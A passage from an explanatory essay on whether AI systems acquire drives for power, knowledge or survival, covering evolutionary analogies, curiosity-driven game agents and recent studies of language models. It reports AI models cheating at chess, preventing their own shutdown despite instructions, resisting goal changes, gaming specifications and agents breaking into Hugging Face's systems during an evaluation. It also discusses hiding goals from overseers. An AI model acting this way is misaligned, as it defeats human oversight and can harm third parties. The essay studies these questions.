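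Another critic disputed Pope's biology. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, including teaching, exposure to hormones before birth and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If evolution had so often produced ways to preserve what a generation learned, it would be surprising if a huge benefit had gone unused until humans developed culture. This objection weakens Pope's explanation of why human abilities grew so fast, but it does less to weaken the contrast between selecting genes and adjusting a network directly.

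The lifetime-learning analogy is also imperfect, because a child starts with hunger, pain and perhaps a liking for smiles, which shape what she learns to want. An AI begins training without any of these and gets only the rewards its developers provide. Developers also discard unsuccessful models and reuse successful designs, so AI systems go through something like selection as well as learning. Some researchers deliberately combine the two, using a process that resembles evolution to choose how a network starts out and then training it from there.

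Each analogy leads to a different prediction about AI, depending on why people want power:

| Why people want power | If training resembles evolution | If training resembles a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate drive** | Training could install power as a final goal, as selection did in humans | AI lacks the inborn reward, so it will not develop the human drive unless developers supply that reward |
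| **Instrumental reasoning** | A trained system that can plan will see that power is useful | A trained system that can plan will see that power is useful |
| **Learned drive** | Training leaves the system without the drive, but it could acquire one later if it keeps learning | Training could itself turn power into a final goal |

The reassuring inference holds in only one of these six cases, where the human drive is innate and training resembles a human lifetime. Someone who believes evolution gave people a drive to dominate should be more worried about AI if she also thinks training works like evolution.

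If a large part of human ambition comes from reasoning, the choice of analogy matters less. Power is useful to a planner however that planner came to exist, so reasoning leads to the same prediction under both analogies.

If training resembles evolution and the drive is learned, an AI would have to acquire the drive while people were using it. A language model's connections are fixed by then, but it can still respond to earlier events in a long session. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of intrinsification under these conditions. They had four language models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. Each model's overall goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it was instructed to pursue profit first and return to its original goal once the fund reached a certain value.

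The researchers compared each model with a version that had pursued only the original goal. If that version put 80% of its available money into low-emission companies and the tested model put in 60%, the tested model scored 0.2 for drift. They also checked whether the tested model failed to sell the high-emission shares it had bought earlier. All four models drifted further from the original goal the longer they had pursued profit, though some drifted much more than others.

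This looks a little like Mill's account of money, but habit is a simpler explanation. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the models became more likely to repeat earlier patterns as the session went on. The models also showed no special attraction to profit. In another test, they were given simulated emails and news reports meant to make them abandon whichever goal they had. With standard instructions, their drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, but only between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to reduce emissions. An AI that had come to want money for its own sake should have been harder to move away from profit.

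The evidence for an inborn drive is stronger for curiosity than for power, but this doesn't imply that AI will lack curiosity, because engineers have sometimes added it deliberately. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent does better if engineers give it an extra reward for discovering things. Samuelson and Swinkels think selection did the same for animals, for a similar reason.

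Influence is a different case because many language models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, much as a child learns from approval. A model may flatter its users simply because people rated flattery highly during training. If it also learned to seek approval in situations unlike those in training, it would have something like a human desire for admiration, even though that desire didn't come from natural selection.

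### Wild animals and domestic ones

Even if training resembles a lifetime, natural selection could still act on AI systems as they compete for customers. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will, because companies copy and modify successful systems, and so AI will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. Because selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected the most selfish and power-hungry systems to spread.

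Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by deciding which ones reproduce, and people often kill dogs that attack humans. Whether selection favours selfishness therefore depends on who or what does the selecting, not on these conditions alone. Wild animals have to compete for resources and avoid being eaten, whereas domestic animals have to suit their owners. So far, AI systems are more like domestic animals, because they do not compete to copy themselves and people decide which ones to develop and release.

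But an owner might not want a gentle animal. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they destroy targets. Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated system can be dangerous. A company could also remain in control of selection but select for influence, by keeping whichever AI sales agent won the most influence over customers.

Competition could also push companies to take risks that none of them would choose alone. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers care about safety and governments regulate the industry. Nuclear power also became safer despite early fears. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has a much wider range of uses and its developers often don't understand how it works. But they add that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding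 genes. Breeders sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes, but their ignorance did not make selection favour selfishness.

Breeders can only select against behaviour they notice, and an AI that understood how people were selecting it might behave well until they stopped watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already need to be selfish to deceive people in this way, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

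That is a fair reply to an argument based only on natural selection, but reasoning could provide the motive instead. Tarsney lists keeping one's final goals among the convergent instrumental goals, and an AI with almost any lasting goal might hide it from people who would otherwise train it to pursue a different one. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set instrumental convergence aside, so their case against evolved selfishness, though strong, doesn't rule out the kind of power-seeking that Russell described.

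They also accept part of Hendrycks's warning. A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds by itself. Similarly, if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time, blind selection could favour those that resisted being switched off. A very intelligent system might instead plan its own improvements. The choices would then be deliberate, but people would no longer be making them.

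### Building in a different drive

Engineers could try to give AI a drive to protect people, rather than rely on it to lack a drive for power. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years. He wanted AI systems that could pursue only objectives people had given them, within hardwired limits. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of the most important of these limits.

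If the human drives for parenting and rank are innate, then an optimisation process can build social motives into a mind, which is somewhat encouraging. But engineers would find it hard to locate an AI's concept of human welfare in advance, just as Turner's engineers would find it hard to locate its concept of trees. Evolution may have relied on crude signs instead, such as a baby's face or cry, and drives built this way can misfire. Small birds, for instance, will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own young out of the nest. An AI with a similarly crude drive might care only that people looked contented, even if they were not.

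Even a mother whose instincts work perfectly has great power over her baby. She decides where it goes and what it eats, and she takes dangerous things out of its hands. An AI that wanted to protect people would have reason to gain control over anything that might harm them, including their own decisions. LeCun's requirement that AI submit to humans addresses this problem, but it could conflict with empathy when a user gives an order that would hurt someone else.

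A protective drive might also be too weak, like the small penalty in the coffee example once the task became valuable enough. LeCun's hardwired limits are meant to avoid this problem by ruling out some actions no matter what the AI could gain from them. But these limits apply only to actions that the designers have managed to define. Zador's force field, for example, would not break a rule against hurting people.

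## What AI systems themselves show

AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they offer a partial test of the three views. If a system that starts with only a goal and an ability to learn comes to seek knowledge or power, then that behaviour does not require an evolved drive, though such a drive could still produce it in people. Game-playing agents offer a much cleaner test than language models because they learned only from a game, while language models learned from human writing.

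### Why designers added curiosity

A reinforcement-learning agent repeats actions that have led to reward, so it has nothing to learn from until it finds a reward. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps and enemies. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) notes that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

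Designers dealt with this problem by adding a reward for curiosity. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built an agent that tries to predict what it will see after each action and gets more reward the more wrong it is:

curiosity reward = (η/2) × (prediction error)²

Here η sets how much curiosity counts. If η is 1, an agent with an error of 0.6 in a new room earns a reward of 0.18. Once it knows the room well enough to reduce the error to 0.1, it earns only 0.005, so it does better to go somewhere else.

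An agent that had to predict every detail could watch leaves blow in the wind indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a network to infer which action the agent had taken from two successive views. Representing leaves did not help the network do this, because the agent could not affect them. The agent then had to predict only what the network represented.

Researchers tested an agent with an added curiosity reward in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*. The game itself gave a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. When the vest was 270 steps away by the best route, the curious agent learned to find it in every training run, while an agent without the curiosity reward never did. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in about two-thirds of runs and the other agent in none. When the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent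 reached the vest. So the curiosity reward helped because it depended on what the agent did not yet know.

A year later, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used another reward based on prediction errors to beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They believed their method was the first to do so without copying a human player or reading the game's internal state.

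### Staying alive out of curiosity

A second study, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received neither the games' points nor a signal that a life had ended, and dying only returned them to the start. Even so, one version of the agent scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games.

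The agents also learned to avoid dying, which sent them back to the start of the game. They had seen that part most often and could predict it best, so it offered little novelty. The agent that Pathak and colleagues trained on *Super Mario Bros.* likewise learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no reward for either.

These agents had no drive to survive, but survival was useful to them, as Russell said it would be to his coffee-fetching robot. They learned to stay alive by trial and error, without needing to reason it out, because staying alive had repeatedly led to new sights. This is good evidence that a goal and experience can produce self-preservation without evolution, at least in a game where dying shows the agent little that is new.

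Burda and colleagues had two curious agents play each other at *Pong*, a tennis-like game, with no reason to win. Their rallies grew longer and longer until the game program broke down. Curiosity gave both agents a reason to keep their opponent in the game and did not make them domineering, but one simple game cannot show that curiosity never leads to conflict.

The agents' curiosity also wasn't much like a person's. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent was rewarded when its predictions were wrong, and it could never learn to predict the next picture, so it kept getting rewarded for changing the channel and took far longer to learn its way to the goal. A person would probably get bored. Rewarding the agent for improving its predictions would avoid this problem, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure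 that improvement.

### How current systems explore

Designers of language models rely much less on curiosity. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, exploration comes mainly from chance. A language model scores every possible next word or part of a word, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model favour high scores less. If the only options are two words with scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 73% of the time at a temperature of 2.

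Many designers also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out. This makes the model try different answers but doesn't reward it for learning something new. Yang and colleagues report that models have performed well both with and without the bonus. *LAD* (2026) cites research in which models lost most of their variety early in training, and describes too little exploration as a serious limit on current methods.

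Curiosity rewards remain one option among several. *CDE* (2025) describes a bonus for answers to which the model itself assigned a low probability. The bonus is capped at a fraction of the task reward so that the model can't score well merely by writing improbable nonsense.

### Learning to explore from the task alone

An agent can also learn to explore because exploring pays. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines with different chances of paying out. It received no reward for curiosity. The odds stayed the same for a number of rounds and then changed, so whatever the model learned about the machines was useful only until the next change. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always knowing the best machine scores 1, it did as follows:

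| Average number of rounds before the odds changed | Score |
|---|---|
| **30** | 0.70 |
| **10** | 0.51 |
| **3** | 0.33 |
| **1** | 0.04 |

The model did well only when it had time to use what it found out. When the researchers limited its memory to the last few rounds, its score fell to about zero. This is what one would expect if exploration were purely a means to an end. In a second task, crossing a grid with holes in it, the model sometimes found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring.

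One result fits less well, because the model still explored the slot machines about as well when Rentschler and Roberts trained it to maximize reward only in the current round. They suggest that its estimates of each machine's value varied much as they would under random sampling, which would lead it to try different machines without seeking information. On the grid, where exploring took more steps, the same change lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.41.

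The model also had help, because its training data came from random actions. It learned from the task reward that exploring was worthwhile, without having to explore to discover this. A child may need similar help, which an inborn tendency to try things would provide.

In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) produce exploration by scoring an agent on the best of several tries. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with a 75% chance that it is behind the left one. With one try, an agent should always choose left. With two tries, if it must use the same probabilities for both, it does better to vary its choice. Always choosing left still wins 75% of the time, while choosing left with a probability of 75% on each try wins about 81% of the time.

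In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model up to three attempts at each task and had it write down what it had learned after each one. In training, success on a later attempt also counted towards the reward for earlier ones, so the model could increase its reward by using its first attempt to gather information. Compared with ordinary training on the same number of attempts, this method raised success rates by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

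An AI agent can seek useful knowledge without any curiosity if it will face a similar problem again and can remember what it learned. A child exploring a playground may be doing the same. It is harder to explain this way why monkeys give up water for information they cannot use. Researchers could test for similar behavior in an AI agent by offering it information during its final attempt, when it is too late to use it. If the agent still gave up reward to get the information, it would have a learned drive for knowledge.

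### Whether curiosity leads to power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a drive to reduce uncertainty could itself make an agent seek power. Their argument concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and plans perfectly. They imagine a choice between a region where an agent could do many things but knows little, and one where it could do less and has less to learn. If both offer the same immediate reward, an agent that cares only about reward may be indifferent. An agent that wants to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open will choose the first, and so gain power without needing it for anything else.

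Hayashi and Takahashi analyse Self-AIXI mathematically. Self-AIXI is a version of AIXI that learns partly by predicting its own actions. They show that a term in its mathematics, the gap between its behaviour and the best possible behaviour, also appears in a formula for estimating empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. The gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

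That conclusion seems too strong. Closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment as high as it can be for the agent's situation, but doesn't give the agent more control over that situation. A prisoner who can do only one thing will soon do it perfectly, and the gap will be zero, but he will have no empowerment. The argument is also purely theoretical. The game-playing agents give some support to the weaker claim that curiosity can make an agent protect its ability to keep exploring.

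### Tests of survival and resources

Language models can describe the uses of power in detail, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether the models act on this knowledge. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, describes two of these tests. In one, models playing chess against a very strong program occasionally cheated by altering the position of the pieces, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. In the other, models working through a series of maths problems received a request to shut themselves down. Some sometimes prevented the shutdown, even when explicitly instructed not to.

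Critics of the shutdown test argue that its instructions were ambiguous. A model asked both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown must decide which request matters more, and it may decide wrongly without caring whether it survives. This explanation is weaker when a model interferes despite an explicit instruction not to, but even that doesn't show that the model reasoned about survival. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so a model could have learned to remove whatever stops it from finishing, much as a rat keeps pressing a lever after long training.

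To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the instructions and the usefulness of the forbidden act separately. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models working at a computer terminal. The tasks had eight versions, which differed in how clear the instructions were, whether the model had permission, whether anyone was monitoring it, how much was at stake, how useful the forbidden act would be and whether an honest route was blocked. Clear instructions should end the behaviour if ambiguity fully explains it, whereas models that reason about means to an end should break the rules more often when that would help them.

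The researchers kept the tasks realistic and the stakes low because a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, or may act out the dramatic story the tester seems to want. They judged each run by what changed on the computer, not by what the model wrote. Breaking instructions in this way was rare across the 1,680 runs, but most of the models did it at least occasionally. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. If every model had the same number of runs, those two did it about eight times as often, on average, as the others.

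Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, also found little power-seeking. They put language models in charge of a simulated computer system and checked whether the models went beyond what the job required to preserve themselves, become more autonomous, acquire resources, alter their environment or hide what they were doing. Another language model judged the runs, and human judgements were used to correct its mistakes. This correction can matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. For example, if a judge catches every real case but also flags 6% of harmless runs, and it flags 8% of all runs, the true rate is only about 2%.

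After correction, the rates ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. When Azarm and Wei explicitly told models to seek power, their method detected the power-seeking every time, so it probably didn't miss obvious cases. A model that seeks power unprompted might be more subtle, though.

Two other problems were more pronounced. Models often resisted changes to their goals, a behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. They also engaged in specification gaming, meeting the stated criterion for success without doing what the designers wanted.

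These low rates are evidence against the idea that any system able to see how power would be useful will pursue it. They are weaker evidence about whether reasoning in general leads to power-seeking, because most of these tasks were short and extra power would have helped little. An accountant with an afternoon's work to finish has no reason to seek a promotion first. Developers also train models not to seek power, as parents and employers train people.

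### What moved the agents at Hugging Face

In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that they seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers.

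On that reading, the agents sought knowledge and gained access as a means to it. They resemble an accountant who searches her director's private files to learn what he rewards. This motive doesn't require a love of power, but it led to an attack on a real company, which supports Russell's point that a machine can be dangerous without loving power.

It is less clear why the agents cared about the scoring. They may have reasoned that understanding it would help them score well. But if training had rewarded them thousands of times for satisfying a scorer, they may have acquired a drive to find out what scorers reward, even when this gained them nothing. METR's finding is compatible with both explanations. It also depends partly on the agents' written accounts of their reasons, which may be incomplete, as people's accounts of their own reasons often are.

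### Ambition learned from human writing

Even a clear case of power-seeking by a language model would not show that goals and learning are enough to produce it, because the model may have copied the behavior from human writing. If the human drive for power evolved, a model could reproduce it by imitating what people wrote. Human writing also includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model that resists shutdown may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

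The same difficulty affects research on exploration. Rentschler and Roberts started with a model already trained on text, as did Jiang and colleagues. That text may have included a good deal about trying new things and learning from failure. The agents in *Doom* and *Mario* were not trained on text, so they are better evidence about what rewards can do by themselves.

In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued against predicting power-seeking from first principles because models' motives are complex. He considers the usual prediction a vague conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions, which some people have mistaken for proof. One assumption is that an AI will be "monomaniacally focused" on a single narrow goal and choose whatever best achieves it. Amodei says Anthropic's research on the personas models adopt has found that their motives are much more complicated.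 In his experience, neat theories about how AI will behave in new situations are often wrong.

Amodei's critics answered that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, which also helps to explain how firms, markets and animals compete. If today's models rarely act on that fact, they said, it may be because they aren't capable enough yet. A defender of Amodei's position replied, much as Thorstad argues, that a model can have an incentive to seek power without being motivated to seek it. Training could teach a model to write good code without making it look for whatever would most increase the chance that the code gets written.

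Amodei argues only that power-seeking isn't inevitable, and he accepts that it could be a real risk. His objection is a good reason not to treat power-seeking as certain, but it doesn't show that a complicated mind is safe, since people also have complicated motives and some become tyrants. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his argument should be judged on the evidence.

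Researchers have begun to separate what models take from text from what they learn later. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes tests that include base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training in how to behave. The researchers add a short ending to each prompt. One ending encourages the model to keep working without interruption and hold on to the resources it needs, and the other tells it to be open and accept being overruled. They then measure

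steering gap = share of power-seeking answers with the first ending − share with the second

If the shares were 60% and 10%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A large gap would suggest that the model has learned to imitate both kinds of behavior and that the prompt determines which one it produces. One sentence of advice would be unlikely to change an ambitious person's behavior that much.

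*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compares versions of the model OLMo-3 saved at different points in its training. The later training rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem, so it does not directly reward power. If success at tasks teaches a model to value power, later versions should seek it more than earlier ones. The researchers use 76 tasks covering six kinds of instrumental behaviour. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and they calculate the share that scores at least 0.5. They also check whether different judges agree.

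This comparison has the considerable advantage of holding the earlier text constant, but 76 tasks allow only a rough estimate. If a quarter of the answers counted as power-seeking, chance alone could move the figure by 10 percentage points in either direction. The test also mostly measures what a model writes about imagined situations, and a model may write about seizing resources without being disposed to seize them.

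### A cleaner experiment

A better experiment would control both what models read and what they are rewarded for. Researchers could train some models on ordinary text and others on text without ambitious people or machines. They could then give half of each group tasks in which extra resources often helped, and the other half tasks in which resources made no difference. Finally, they could test all the models on new tasks, after first making sure that each one understood whether extra resources would be useful. The main explanations predict different results:

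| Source of the power-seeking | Models that should show it | If extra resources are plainly useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Human writing** | Those that read about ambition | It continues wherever the situation resembles a story about ambition |
| **A learned drive** | Those whose training tasks rewarded gaining resources | It continues, at least at first |
| **Instrumental reasoning** | All that can plan well enough | It stops |

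More than one explanation could be right, in which case the results would be mixed. To test instrumental convergence, researchers would need to give the models several different final goals. They would also have to let some models keep learning during the test, because a learned drive cannot fade in a model whose connections are fixed.

The hardest part of testing whether a language model would seek power without human examples would be removing ambition from its training text. Ambition appears in history books, job advertisements and fairy tales, and a model trained on none of these might not understand people well enough to seek influence over them. Game-playing agents avoid this problem because they need no text. Researchers could put several of them in a world where one agent can control what the others can do, without rewarding any of them for gaining that control. If agents with different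 goals still competed for that position, and gave it up once it became useless, this would be much clearer evidence than any language model has provided so far that power-seeking can arise without an inborn drive or a human example.
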